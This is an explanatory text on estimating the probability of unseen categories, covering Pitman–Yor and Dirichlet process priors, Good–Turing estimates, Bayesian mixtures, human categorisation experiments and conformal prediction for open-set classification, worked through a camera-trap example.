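The difference comes from the species proportions that each prior makes likely. Both models can generate proportions by breaking a stick of length 1. The first species to appear gets a random part of the stick, the second gets a random part of the remainder, and so on. With θ = 1 and σ = 0, each break takes half of what is left on average, so the first ten species leave an average of 0.1% for all the others. With θ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the first break takes a quarter on average, the second takes a fifth of the remainder, and later breaks take still smaller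 fractions. Ten species then leave an average of 23%. These large remainders produce a power-law tail like the one Ayed and colleagues studied, with σ in place of their α.

Lijoi, Prünster and Zhang (2026), in *Ferguson's Dirichlet Process Breakthrough*, list linguistics, networks and population genetics among the fields where logarithmic growth can be too restrictive. Long texts, for example, keep introducing new words. The simpler Dirichlet process can still give usable estimates on such data. Favaro and Sesia (2022), in *Bayesian nonparametric estimation of coverage probabilities and distinct counts from sketched data*, used it to estimate the missing mass from compressed summaries of viral DNA, English literature and internet addresses. Some of these datasets had power-law tails, and the estimates were often reasonable when the tails were not too heavy. They used the Dirichlet process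 partly because the Pitman–Yor version was hard to compute for compressed data.

### Learning the two parameters from the sample

The examples so far used hand-picked values of θ and σ, and changing σ from 0 to 0.5 changed the answer fourfold. A Bayesian can also put a prior on these parameters and update it using the counts. The same multiplication as in the zebra and elephant example gives the probability of the observed grouping for any θ and σ. Values that make the grouping more probable gain weight in the posterior.

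Suppose someone considers only three settings and gives each a prior probability of one third.

| Setting | Probability that the next species is new | Expected new species in 40 more photographs | Probability of the sample, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1, σ = 0 | 0.048 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| θ = 1, σ = 0.5 | 0.190 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| θ = 2.5, σ = 0 | 0.111 | 2.6 | 3.3 |

Dividing each number in the last column by their sum gives the updated weights, which are about 16%, 32% and 53%. The weighted average probability of a new species is 0.126, and the expected number in 40 more photographs is 3.3. A full analysis works the same way but replaces the three settings with a continuous range. Favaro and Sesia use empirical Bayes, a simpler method that keeps only the values that fit the data best.

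For the camera-trap sample, that shortcut would hide a lot of uncertainty. The best fit is close to θ = 2.5 and σ = 0, but the best fit with σ = 0.5 makes the sample about 70% as probable. With twenty photographs, we can hardly distinguish logarithmic growth from a power law, so the prior on σ strongly influences any long-range forecast.

Learning the parameters also changes which features of the sample affect the prediction. In the restaurant process with a learned θ, a sample with many species raises both the estimate of θ and the probability of another new species, which removes the earlier limitation. A learned σ makes the group sizes matter too. Suppose the 20 photographs had again contained six species, but with counts of 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 3. With θ and σ fixed, the formula would give the same probability of a new species as before. With the three settings in the table, the weight on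 σ = 0.5 falls from 32% to 3%, and the probability of a new species drops from 0.126 to 0.100. An even sample with no singletons suggests that few rare species remain. Zabell credits Turing with first noticing that such patterns in the counts carry information.

### How the Bayesian estimate relates to Good–Turing

The Good–Turing estimate is the number of singletons divided by n, whereas the Pitman–Yor formula contains the number of species and no singletons at all. Favaro, Nipoti and Teh (2014), in *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics*, proved that the two nevertheless agree in large samples from a Pitman–Yor model with σ between 0 and 1. If Φ₁ is the number of singletons, then

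(θ + Kσ) / (θ + n) ≈ Φ₁ / n ≈ Kσ / n

and the ratio of any two of these expressions tends to one as n grows. The reason is that the share of species seen exactly once tends to σ. In the camera-trap sample three of the six species are singletons, which matches σ = 0.5 exactly, so Φ₁/n and Kσ/n are both 0.15. The Pitman–Yor estimate of 0.19 is higher only because θ = 1 still matters with 20 photographs. With θ = 0 it would also be 0.15.

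The theorem covers the observed species too. For σ = 0.5, the model implies that in the long run 50% of the species have one photograph, 12.5% have two and 6.25% have three. With six species, that would be 3, 0.75 and 0.375 species. The plain Good–Turing method gave the hyenas a probability of zero because no species had exactly three photographs. Replacing that count of zero with the smoothed value of 0.375 gives the hyenas a probability of 3 × 0.375/20, or 0.056. The Pitman–Yor formula gives 0.071 without a separate smoothing step.

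The agreement depends on the prior matching the tail of the species distribution. Suppose a reserve has only nine species, and 10,000 photographs show each of them many times. There are no singletons, so Good–Turing correctly gives zero. The Pitman–Yor formula with θ = 1 and σ = 0.5 gives 5.5/10,001, or about one new species in every 1,800 photographs. Learning σ from the counts would reduce this error, because a sample without singletons is improbable when σ is 0.5.

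The Bayesian model's assumptions let it give a whole distribution for the missing mass. With θ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the missing mass in the camera-trap example has a 95% probability of lying between 6% and 38%. For the same sample, Favaro and Naulet's assumption-free interval ran from 0 to 100%. But changing σ to 0 shifts the Bayesian range to between 0.1% and 17%, so much of the apparent precision comes from the choice of prior.

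### The wider family of models

Other partition models relax the second axiom. *Are Gibbs-type priors the most natural generalization of the Dirichlet process?* (2015) classifies models by what determines the probability of a new category. If this probability depends only on the sample size, the model must be a Dirichlet process. If it may also depend on the number of categories seen, the model belongs to a larger family, the Gibbs-type priors. *On Johnson's "sufficientness" postulates for features-sampling models* (2021) explains that the Pitman–Yor model is the member of this family in which the probability of an existing category depends only on that category's count and the sample size. In other Gibbs-type models, the probability of an existing category can also depend on the number of categories seen.

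The family includes models with a limited number of categories, which have a negative σ. If a reserve has r species, we can set θ = r|σ| in the Pitman–Yor formula, and the probability of a new species becomes

|σ|(r − K) / (r|σ| + n)

With σ = −1 and r = 10, this gives 4/30 for the camera-trap sample, which is Laplace's add-one estimate for ten species. Once all ten have appeared, the probability of a new species is zero, so these models violate the first axiom. They suit a reserve known to have a finite number of species, and if that number is unknown, r can be given a prior.

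Favaro and colleagues conjectured that their link with Good–Turing extends to every Gibbs-type prior in large samples, where the differences between these priors would fade. In small samples, the priors can still differ. A more flexible model would let the probability of a new category depend directly on all the counts, even when the model's parameters are fixed. Lijoi and colleagues report that statisticians know only a few such models, and that finding a class of them with both of Ferguson's desired properties remains an open problem.

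### When the order carries information

All these models assume exchangeability, so their predictions don't depend on when each species appeared. If the leopard, the lion and the porcupine were the last three of the 20 photographs, the probability of another new species with θ = 1 and σ = 0.5 would be 4/21, the same as if they had been the first three. If the photographs were exchangeable, the three singletons would occupy the last three places in only one of every 1,140 samples on average. An ecologist who saw this pattern might reasonably suspect a change of season, a migration or a moved camera, and would expect more new species than the formula predicts.

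Some models need only a weaker assumption, called partial exchangeability. If one camera stands by a river and another on dry grassland, the photographs from each camera may be exchangeable among themselves even though the two sets are not interchangeable. Models for such data can give each camera its own species proportions and still use one camera's records to improve predictions for the other. Lijoi and colleagues also describe recent work that extends species-sampling models to data that are not exchangeable.

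A model with a long record adapts especially slowly to an abrupt change. Suppose a camera has taken 10,000 photographs of 40 African species when someone moves it to Brazil. With θ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the probability that the next photograph shows a new species is 21/10,001, or 0.21%. If the first ten Brazilian photographs show ten new species, the probability of another new species rises only to 26/10,011, or 0.26%. Learning θ and σ from the counts would help little, because the updated weights also do not depend on whether the ten new species arrived one after another.

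## How are past counts combined with what the new input looks like?

A photograph of an animal with a long snout and rabbit-like ears should raise the probability of a new species above the estimate from counts alone, and a photograph of a zebra should lower it. Bayes' rule makes this adjustment by multiplying each category's prior probability by a measure of how well the photograph fits that category.

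That measure is a density. A photograph's features, written x, are numbers on a continuous scale, so any exact list of values has a probability of zero. A density gives the probability per unit of feature space instead. If zebras often produce features close to x, the density of x among zebras is high. With the Pitman–Yor rule as the prior, the weights are

existing category with nₖ observations: (nₖ − σ) × density of x within that category

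new category: (θ + Kσ) × density of x averaged over all categories that might exist

Dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights gives the posterior probabilities. The prior's denominator, θ + n, cancels because it is the same for every category.

There are no photographs of an unseen species from which to estimate its density, so the model needs a base distribution, which is a prior over what a category could look like. The photograph's density under an unseen species is its average density over this prior. If the prior contained five equally likely kinds of animal, and the photograph had a density of 0.25 under one and almost zero under the others, the average would be about 0.05.

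Here is the calculation for a twenty-first photograph from the African reserve, using that value for a new species and invented densities for the known ones.

| Species | Earlier photographs | Density of x | Posterior, θ = 1, σ = 0 | Posterior, θ = 1, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 10 | 0.01 | 61% | 31% |
| Elephant | 5 | 0.002 | 6% | 3% |
| Hyena | 2 | 0.001 | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Leopard, lion or porcupine (each) | 1 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
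| New species | 0 | 0.05 | 30% | 65% |

In the σ = 0 column, the zebra's weight is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 and the new species' weight is 1 × 0.05 = 0.05. All the weights add up to 0.165, so the posterior for a new species is 0.05/0.165, or 0.30. The photograph fits a new species five times as well as it fits a zebra, but the ten earlier zebras give that species ten times the prior weight of a new one, which has a strength of 1. A discount of 0.5 raises the prior weight of a new species from 1 to 4, which makes a new species more probable than a zebra. Averaging over the three settings that the previous section weighed against the counts gives a new species a probability of 0.55. A closed-set classifier with the same densities would leave out the last row and call the animal a zebra with a probability of 87%.

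Appearance can also correct a prior that is wrong because the source has changed. In the earlier example of a camera moved to Brazil after 10,000 African photographs, the prior odds against a new species were about 475 to 1. A single photograph of a tapir could overcome those odds if the density of its features under the base distribution were more than 475 times their average density under the known species. A photograph of a jaguar probably could not, because its features may be close to a leopard's.

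### How much depends on the base distribution

The density of 0.05 in the example depends on the choice of base distribution. Spreading the same distribution over ten times as much feature space would cut the density to about 0.005 and, with σ = 0, lower the posterior for a new species from 30% to 4%. Rao warns that results are most sensitive to the prior when the data are ambiguous. He reports that statisticians often choose a base distribution with heavy tails and put further priors on its parameters, so that the known categories help determine how widely new ones might be spread. The six species in the sample would provide little evidence about this spread.

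The problem grows with the number of features. Suppose that each species' features follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, and that photographs of new species follow a normal distribution s times as wide, centred on the zebras. Let D be the photograph's distance from the average zebra, in standard deviations. With σ = 0 and d features, "new species" becomes more probable than "zebra" when D² exceeds

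[2 ln(nₖ/θ) + 2d ln s] / (1 − 1/s²)

The first term contains the counts, and the second contains the width of the base distribution. Only the second term is multiplied by the number of features. The table uses θ = 1.

| Features | Zebra photographs | Base width s | D² above which "new" wins | Average D² of a real zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 18.6 | 1 |
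| 1 | 10 | 20 | 10.6 | 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 470 | 100 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 479 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 605 | 100 |

With a single feature, having 100 times as many zebra photographs affects the answer far more than doubling the base width does. With 100 features, the base width matters far more, and the counts hardly matter. For an animal at D² = 550, the odds are then more than 10¹⁷ to 1 that it is new if the base width is 10, but about 900 billion to 1 that it is a zebra if the base width is 20. Both answers look certain, and they differ only because of the base width, which is an assumption about animals that nobody has photographed.

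These extreme odds also come from treating the 100 features as independent. Real features overlap in what they measure, so a model that ignores their correlations counts the same evidence several times. One remedy is to use fewer features. Rao describes this in spike sorting, where neuroscientists assign electrical pulses from an implanted electrode to an unknown number of neurons. They typically compress each pulse's shape to a few dimensions before fitting the model.

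### Using the features of a neural network

The features of a trained network are a compressed description of a picture, so they are a natural input for such a model. Suppose again that the features of each class follow a normal distribution, this time with correlations that all classes share. The logarithm of a known class's weight is then the logarithm of its count, minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance from x to the centre of the class, plus a constant. This distance is adjusted for how much the features vary and how they are correlated. The expression for a new category has the same form but uses a wider distribution. Comparing a known class with a new category therefore means comparing two distances, with a correction for the counts.

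Many detectors for neural networks score inputs by such distances without an explicit prior over categories. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) connects the distance to the models described here. The connection shows that a distance score depends on assumptions about the shape of each known class and the spread of new ones. It also suggests that counts would help for classes with few examples. If a class has only five training pictures, its centre is poorly known. A full Bayesian calculation widens the class's density to allow for that, whereas a plain distance is calculated as if the centre were exact.

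*DP-BOA* (2026) applies a Dirichlet process to "on-the-fly category discovery", in which a system must handle inputs one at a time. Each input either joins an existing category or starts a new one, which later inputs can then join. A system of this kind could group fifty tapirs into one new category, whereas a detector that only flags unfamiliar inputs would flag each tapir without grouping them.

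A prior cannot restore information that the network has discarded. If a network gives a dog much the same features as a cat, as Li and colleagues' network did, those features have a high density under "cat", and Bayes' rule will favour "cat" under almost any reasonable base distribution.

### When the photographs have no labels

If nobody has labelled the earlier photographs, the model must work out which photographs belong together as well as whether the latest one is new. A Dirichlet process mixture does both. It assumes that photographs fall into groups according to the Chinese restaurant process, that each group draws its typical appearance from the base distribution, and that the photographs in a group vary around that appearance.

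An exact answer would require adding up the probabilities of all possible groupings. Twenty photographs have about 52 trillion. The usual solution is to start from some arbitrary grouping and improve it by reassigning one photograph at a time:

1. Take one photograph out of its group. If the group is now empty, delete it.
2. Calculate the weight of each remaining group and of a new group, using the formula at the start of this section with σ = 0.
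3. Assign the photograph at random, with probabilities proportional to these weights. If it starts a new group, draw an appearance for that group that fits the photograph.
4. After doing this for every photograph, draw a new typical appearance for each group from the values that suit its current members.

Because the model is exchangeable, the method can treat any photograph as the latest one. If it were reassigning the photograph in the first table, the photograph would have a 61% chance of joining the zebras and a 30% chance of starting a new group. Over many passes, each grouping appears about as often as its posterior probability. Rao gives 5,000 to 10,000 passes as typical, with the early ones discarded. If two photographs are in the same group in 70% of the remaining passes, the model gives a 70% probability that they belong together.

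The sampler can get stuck because it moves photographs one at a time. Suppose one group contains ten photographs that could equally well be two species with five photographs each. The first photograph to leave starts a group of one. At its next turn, if θ = 1, rejoining the other nine has nine times the prior weight of starting a new group. Even if both arrangements are probable, the steps between them are improbable, so the sampler can spend thousands of passes in one and never reach the other. Rao recommends adding moves that split or merge whole groups at once. Faster methods replace the posterior with a simpler approximation, but the resulting error is hard to measure.

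### Why the number of groups can be wrong

People often use the number of groups in such a model to estimate how many species, populations or cell types exist. Miller and Harrison (2013), in *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, proved that this estimate can stay wrong no matter how much data there is. Their motivating example is a study in which geneticists fitted a Dirichlet process mixture to DNA from 216 impalas to find out how many distinct populations there were. The impalas came from two subspecies, one of them much reduced by drought and poaching. Other studies used the same software on organisms from avocados to geckos, and Miller and Harrison point out that officials may base conservation policy on such results.

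The theorem applies to data from a fixed, finite number of components, the true sources behind the groups. It covers Pitman–Yor mixtures with fixed θ and σ, including the Dirichlet process, and many common component distributions, including the normal. Even when the model specifies the components' shape correctly, the posterior probability of the correct number of groups does not approach one.

Suppose all n photographs show the same species and θ = 1. The Ewens formula gives the grouping that puts them all together a prior weight of (n − 1)!. Moving one particular photograph into its own group reduces the weight to (n − 2)!, which is n − 1 times smaller, but there are n photographs to choose from. Together, the groupings with one stray photograph therefore have n/(n − 1) times the prior probability of the single group. This ratio is 1.05 for 20 photographs and 1.0001 for 10,000, so a larger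 sample does not make strays less likely under the prior.

The photographs' appearance doesn't settle the matter either, because putting one photograph in a group of its own mainly affects how well the model fits that photograph. If the base distribution gives a photograph, on average, one tenth of the density that its own species does, the odds of one such stray against none are about 1 to 10 at any sample size. In simulations with four components, Miller and Harrison found a few tiny extra groups beside the four large ones.

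They describe the result as a misapplication of the model rather than a defect. A Dirichlet process mixture assumes infinitely many components, so data from only four components contradict its assumptions, though it still estimates the overall density of the data well. They recommend a model with a prior on the number of components for anyone who wants to estimate that number. They add that that model's estimates would probably be much worse if the assumed shape of the components were wrong.

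Their proof holds θ fixed, but most users learn it from the data. In *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (2022), Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues proved that learning θ can make the number of groups converge to the truth. In their examples, the estimate of θ shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, which makes strays ever less likely. Their main theorem requires the components to have bounded, well-separated ranges. For normal distributions, which are unbounded, they proved convergence only for data in which every observation is identical. Miller and Harrison had conjectured that inconsistency could persist with a learned θ, and these results leave that question open for overlapping normal components. *CliPS* (2026) nevertheless treats Dirichlet process mixtures as a valid way to infer the number of clusters, provided that θ has a prior.

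Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters*, extended the negative result to other Gibbs-type priors and to some models with a finite number of components. They also proved that a correction applied after fitting, which others had introduced for the Dirichlet process, gives a consistent estimate for a wider set of models. But these results assume that the model has the right shape for the components. They cite a proof that, when the shape is wrong, the estimated number of components grows without limit, even in models with a prior on that number. This seems the more serious problem for photographs. Zebras seen from the side, from behind and in infrared are unlikely to form one bell-shaped cloud of features, and with enough data a mixture of normal distributions may need several groups to describe them.

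*Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, 2026) examines these extra groups when the shape is right, θ is fixed and the data come from K components. The number of groups keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of the sample size, but the share of observations outside the K largest groups shrinks towards zero. The model's total probability for components beyond the first K falls almost as fast as 1/√n, which is 1% for 10,000 photographs if we ignore constants. So the estimated number of species may be wrong while nearly every photograph is in a sensible group.

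Ascolani concludes that the data determine the model to a precision of about 1/√n, and that the prior strongly affects anything finer. In large samples, the probability that the next photograph starts a new group, θ/(θ + n), is smaller than 1/√n, so it is one of the quantities that depend most on the prior.

### How people combine counts and appearance

Psychologists have used the same models to describe how people form categories. In 1991 John Anderson proposed a "rational model" in which any two objects have a fixed probability c of belonging to the same category. Later researchers showed that this is the Chinese restaurant process with θ = (1 − c)/c. Anderson used c = 0.3, which gives a θ of about 2.3, so an unseen category has roughly the same prior weight as a category with two known members.

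Navarro and Kemp tested this model and its extensions in four online experiments. In the first, 200 people read lists of insects caught in traps, with codes such as GX12 in place of species names. There were 29 lists, one for every way of dividing up to six insects into species. For each list, they used a slider to give the probability that the next insect would belong to a new species. The analysis covers the 158 people whose answers followed a common pattern. Most of the others had apparently reversed the scale or answered at random, and including them made little difference to the averages.

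One more insect of a familiar species lowered the judged probability of a new species by 9.2 percentage points on average, and one insect of a new species raised it by 7.5. The Pitman–Yor rule can produce this increase, but the plain restaurant process cannot, because its probability of a new category falls with every observation. Over the 29 lists, the total squared error was 1.138 for the restaurant process and 0.030 for the Pitman–Yor rule with two fitted parameters.

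The second experiment tested whether people also respond to how evenly the insects are spread across species. Another 200 people judged 32 lists, each with 12 insects from two to ten species. Each additional species raised the judged probability of a new one by 7.3 points on average. Moving one insect from a common species to a rarer one lowered it by 0.9 points. A model that learns σ from the counts can produce this small effect, but one with fixed θ and σ cannot.

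In the third experiment, people could see the objects. Nearly 400 participants learned nonsense names for simple shapes that varied along one dimension, such as size. They then saw another shape and either gave it one of the names or pressed a button labeled "new". In every condition, the nearest known category had a single member, and the test shape was either near it or farther away. Participants chose "new" for 47% of the near shapes and 71% of the far ones, so similarity mattered.

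Counts mattered too, in a less obvious way. Adding members to a distant category made people less willing to answer "new", although they almost never chose the distant category itself. They gave the test shape to the nearest category instead. With fixed parameters, Bayes' rule cannot explain this. The prior odds of a new category against a category with one member are

(θ + Kσ) / (1 − σ)

and the size of the distant category does not appear. If people learn θ and σ as they go, the extra members become evidence that new categories are rare in general, which changes the odds between the other two options. The model with both parameters learned had a squared error of 0.06, compared with 0.22 when they were fixed. Unlike the first two experiments, this one found no clear increase in "new" answers when an additional category appeared.

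Changing the counts had also changed the spacing of the visible shapes, so appearance might have caused part of the effect. The fourth experiment, again with nearly 400 people, therefore hid most of the earlier objects in its main conditions. Participants saw the names of up to four objects but a picture of only one, and then classified a near or a far shape. They still answered "new" less often when familiar categories had more members, even when they could not see those members, and modestly more often when there were more categories. None of the models fit the condition in which participants had seen only one object in total, where they answered "new" unusually often. Navarro and Kemp suggest that these participants may have thought they were being asked whether the two shapes looked different.

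All four experiments test what people do. They can't show whether people's answers are correct, because the traps and shapes had no true probability of a new category to compare them with, and Navarro and Kemp make no strong claim that any of their models is the right standard. They also expect the pattern to depend on the subject matter. People may think there are always more insect species to find, but in a small box of chocolates each new kind uses up one of the few that remain, so the same evidence could make another new kind less likely.

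## Can predictions carry a guarantee when unseen categories are possible?

The Bayesian probability of a new species depended heavily on assumptions about animals that nobody had photographed. Conformal prediction doesn't need such assumptions, but it outputs a set of labels, such as "leopard or lion", rather than one label with a probability. The user picks an error level α, and the set contains the true label with a probability of at least 1 − α, so at least 90% for α = 0.1. The guarantee requires only exchangeable data. It holds even for a poor classifier, though the sets will be larger.

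### Ranking each candidate label

The method needs a calibration set of labelled photographs held out from the classifier's training. For each photograph, it computes an oddness score for the true label, such as one minus the softmax probability of that label. Suppose there are 19 calibration photographs, and the six highest scores are 0.42, 0.50, 0.61, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.96.

When a new photograph arrives, the method tries each known label on it and ranks the resulting score among the old ones. The rank gives the label's conformal p-value, where n is the number of calibration photographs:

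p(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the score of label y) / (n + 1)

| Candidate label | Softmax probability | Oddness | Calibration scores at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopard | 60% | 0.40 | 6 | 7/20 = 0.35 |
| Lion | 25% | 0.75 | 2 | 3/20 = 0.15 |
| Hyena | 12% | 0.88 | 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| Zebra | 3% | 0.97 | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 |

The prediction set contains every label whose p-value is above α. With α = 0.1, that means leopard and lion.

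This works because the true label's score and the 19 calibration scores are exchangeable, so the true label's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The method drops the true label only if its score is one of the two highest, which happens 10% of the time.

### Why a new category breaks the guarantee

This argument assumes that the true label is among the candidates. If the photograph shows an aardvark and nobody has labelled an aardvark before, the set cannot contain the truth. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, prove that the coverage, meaning the probability that the set contains the true label, then lies between two limits:

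lower limit: 1 − α − P(new)

upper limit: 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) or 1 − P(new), whichever is smaller

One example uses the Dirichlet process, in which the next case after n observations belongs to a new category with probability θ/(θ + n). When θ and n are both 100, this probability is 0.5, so coverage cannot exceed 0.5 and has a lower limit of 0.4, although the target is 0.9 (α = 0.1).

Neither a better classifier nor a smaller α would put an unseen category in the prediction set. If the Good–Turing estimate of 0.15 for the camera-trap sample is right, a set that always lists all six known species still omits the correct one 15% of the time. However, coverage falls short of its target by at most the probability of a new category. If one case in 1,000 belongs to a new category, the shortfall is at most 0.1 percentage points.

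### Adding a placeholder for new categories

In their remedy, conformal Good–Turing classification, Xie and colleagues add a placeholder to the possible answers. They call it a "joker", and it stands for every category that the data do not contain. A joker in every set would cover all new categories but would tell the user very little. The method therefore tests the hypothesis that the next label is new, and leaves the joker out when the test rejects it. The p-value for this hypothesis is

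(number of singletons + 1) / (n + 1)

where n now counts all the labelled cases. For the 20 camera-trap photographs, with their three singletons, it is 4/21, or 0.19. The Good–Turing estimate was 3/20.

The two extra 1s come from counting the new photograph itself. As in the argument for Good–Turing, if 21 photographs include m singletons, the last photograph shows one of them with probability m/21. When it does, the first 20 photographs contain m − 1 singletons, so the p-value is m/21. The test removes the joker only if m/21 is below the error level, so the probability of wrongly removing it is also below that level. Xie and colleagues prove that no smaller p-value that is a fixed function of the counts alone is valid.

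The error level limits how often a label is new and the joker is missing. It does not limit the share of new labels that the method misses. If 2% of cases have new labels and the error level is 5%, the method can miss every new label without violating the guarantee.

The p-value so far is the same for every photograph, but a second version also uses appearance. It trains a familiarity score on the species with at least two photographs, here zebras, elephants and hyenas, and uses the singletons as stand-ins for species that the camera has not yet photographed. In the formula, it replaces the number of singletons with the number that score as at least as familiar as the new photograph. If the new photograph shows a zebra and scores as more familiar than the leopard, the lion and the porcupine, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and a test at 5% removes the joker. If it shows an animal with a long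 snout and scores as less familiar than all three, the p-value is 4/21 and the joker stays.

The method also tests the opposite hypothesis, that the label has occurred before. If it rejects this hypothesis, the prediction set contains only the joker. This can happen only when new labels are very common and the sample is large, and it is impossible with the 20 camera-trap photographs. If the two tests reject both hypotheses or neither, the set contains the joker and the usual known labels.

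The prediction set can now miss the truth in three ways. The ranking can drop the correct known label, the joker can be missing when the label is new, and the set can contain only the joker when the label is known. Each error has its own level, and if the three levels add up to α, the coverage is at least 1 − α. If the user splits a total error level of 10% equally between the ranking and the removal of the joker, the hyena's p-value of 0.10 in the table above exceeds the ranking's new level of 0.05. The set therefore grows to leopard, lion and hyena, plus the joker unless the test removes it.

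When the number of categories is limited, this drawback shrinks as data accumulate. With ten species and 1,099 photographs, for example, the p-value for a new label can never exceed 11/1,100, or 1%, so setting aside one percentage point of the budget is enough to leave out the joker every time.

### Results on simulated data and on faces

Xie and colleagues first tested conformal Good–Turing classification on 2,000 simulated cases from a Dirichlet process, with a target coverage of 90%. They raised θ from 0 to 1,000, which made new categories more common. At θ = 1,000, a third of the test cases belong to new categories, so ordinary conformal prediction can cover at most 67%. Its coverage fell below the target as θ rose, and was lowest for categories with at most one earlier example. Conformal Good–Turing classification met the target throughout.

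Using appearance made the answers more informative. At θ = 1,000, a sample of 2,000 has about 667 singletons on average, so the p-value from counts alone is about 0.33, and every set would include the joker. The version that used the familiarity score removed the joker most often.

The sets also became substantially smaller when Xie and colleagues put every singleton into the training data. The usual random split puts some singletons into the calibration set, where the classifier cannot learn from them. Moving them all into training breaks the exchangeability between calibration and test cases, but the researchers know the selection rule, so they can correct for it by giving the calibration scores unequal weights.

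The next experiment used photographs of 2,000 celebrities from CelebA, a public collection, with a target of 80%. The labelled sample ranged from 2,000 to 6,000 pictures. If every person were equally common, about 37% of test pictures would show someone new with the smallest sample, and about 5% with the largest. As these shares suggest, ordinary conformal prediction fell short of the target when the sample was small. The new method met it at every sample size. As before, putting the singletons into training made the sets much smaller.

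In both experiments, the test cases came from the same source as the labelled ones, so the method's main assumption held by design. The theorem requires the three error levels to be fixed in advance, but the researchers chose them by cross-validation to keep sets small and avoid unnecessary jokers. This did not visibly harm coverage. The researchers also acknowledge that dividing the budget can make sets larger than necessary, especially when no new categories exist.

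### Testing whether an input comes from another source

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, instead use the same ranking to test whether an input comes from the same distribution as the calibration data. The test needs no labels, and any detector can supply the familiarity score. The p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1), where k is the number of the n calibration inputs that look no more familiar than the new one. A system that flags inputs with p-values of at most 0.05 will flag, on average, at most 5% of familiar inputs.

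The two methods should treat an aardvark from the reserve differently. Xie and colleagues' method should include the joker in its set because the aardvark belongs to a new category. But the aardvark comes from the usual source, so flagging it would be a false alarm in Bates and colleagues' method. The methods also control opposite errors. The joker test limits how often the system misses a new category. The outlier test limits how often it flags inputs from the usual source, but doesn't guarantee how many inputs from other sources it will catch.

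The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, and most users have only one. Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the false-alarm rate across such sets. With 100 calibration pictures and α = 0.1, about one set in 18 leads to a rate above 15%. With 1,600 pictures, even a rate of 12% is very unlikely. They also raise the p-values so that the guarantee holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration pictures, this adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038, so the system will miss some outliers it would otherwise have flagged.

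Dependence between the p-values causes more trouble when someone tests a whole batch of pictures for outliers. Fisher's combination test sums the logarithms of the p-values and assumes that the p-values are independent. But conformal p-values are all computed from the same calibration set, so an unusual set distorts all of them in the same direction. Bates and colleagues show that in large samples, with three times as many test pictures as calibration pictures, a Fisher test at the 5% level raises a false alarm for 20.5% of clean batches. For the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least 72%, and they derive a correction for the problem.

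The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false warnings among all warnings. It sorts the p-values of m inputs, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and flags the inputs with the k smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this limit holds for conformal p-values without correcting the procedure, again on average over calibration sets.

The procedure would help with the earlier example of 10,000 pictures, ten of them unfamiliar, where only one warning in a hundred was right. But it would need a large calibration set. It can flag just the ten unfamiliar pictures at α = 0.1 only if all their p-values are at most 10 × 0.1/10,000, or 0.0001. With n calibration pictures, the smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), so this requires at least 9,999 calibration pictures.

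Several detectors can also score the same picture. If five detectors each flag 5% of familiar pictures, a system that flags a picture when any of them does could flag up to 25%. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) combines detectors by applying a procedure modelled on Benjamini–Hochberg to their conformal p-values. It points out that the proof by Bates and colleagues requires independent test statistics. Different detectors' scores for the same picture are unlikely to be independent, so that proof does not cover them.

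### Coverage of single species and single inputs

Overall coverage of 90% can hide large differences between species. If zebras make up 80% of the pictures and their prediction sets contain the correct species 98% of the time, the sets for all other species need to contain it only 58% of the time. Xie and colleagues note that no method can guarantee coverage for every possible input without stronger assumptions or infinite data.

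A guarantee for each species is possible if the method compares a candidate label only with calibration pictures of that species. This calibration is impossible for a species with no pictures. With only five, the p-value cannot fall below 1/6, so at α = 0.1 the species would appear in every set. Ding et al. (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, offer methods that balance small sets against good coverage within each class, and demonstrate them on image collections with 1,081 and 8,142 classes.

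### New categories that look familiar

Ngnie (2026) proves in *CP-POL + PPI* that no test based on features alone can recognise new categories in every situation. For example, one reserve might contain only zebras and another only an unknown species with exactly the same features. Any detector based on those features would flag the same share of pictures as new in both. If it flagged 30%, it would misclassify 30% of the pictures in the first reserve and 70% in the second. Whatever share it flags, it will misclassify at least half the pictures in one of the reserves.

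Xie and colleagues' coverage theorem is compatible with this result because a prediction set can contain both "zebra" and the joker. Ngnie's method answers "novel" only when no known label passes the conformal test, so its coverage depends on how many of the inputs from new categories it detects. If 15% of inputs are from new categories and α = 0.1, the guaranteed coverage is 76.5% when it detects none of them, 84% when it detects half and 91.5% when it detects all. A jaguar that the classifier confidently labels "leopard" would count as a miss. Ngnie recovers the full guarantee by assuming that inputs from new categories always have an oddness score above some threshold, but a jaguar's score may be lower.

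### When exchangeability fails

Suppose again that a camera takes 10,000 photographs of 40 African species and then moves to Brazil. If every African species appears at least twice, there are no singletons, and the p-value for a new label is 1/10,001 whatever the next photograph shows, even in the version of the test that uses appearance. Almost every photograph now shows a new species, but at any ordinary error level the test removes the joker from every set, so coverage for the new species is zero.

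An outlier test could flag many of these photographs, because it compares their appearance with the calibration data. But if the share of infrared pictures rises after calibration, the test may also flag far more than 5% of ordinary leopards.

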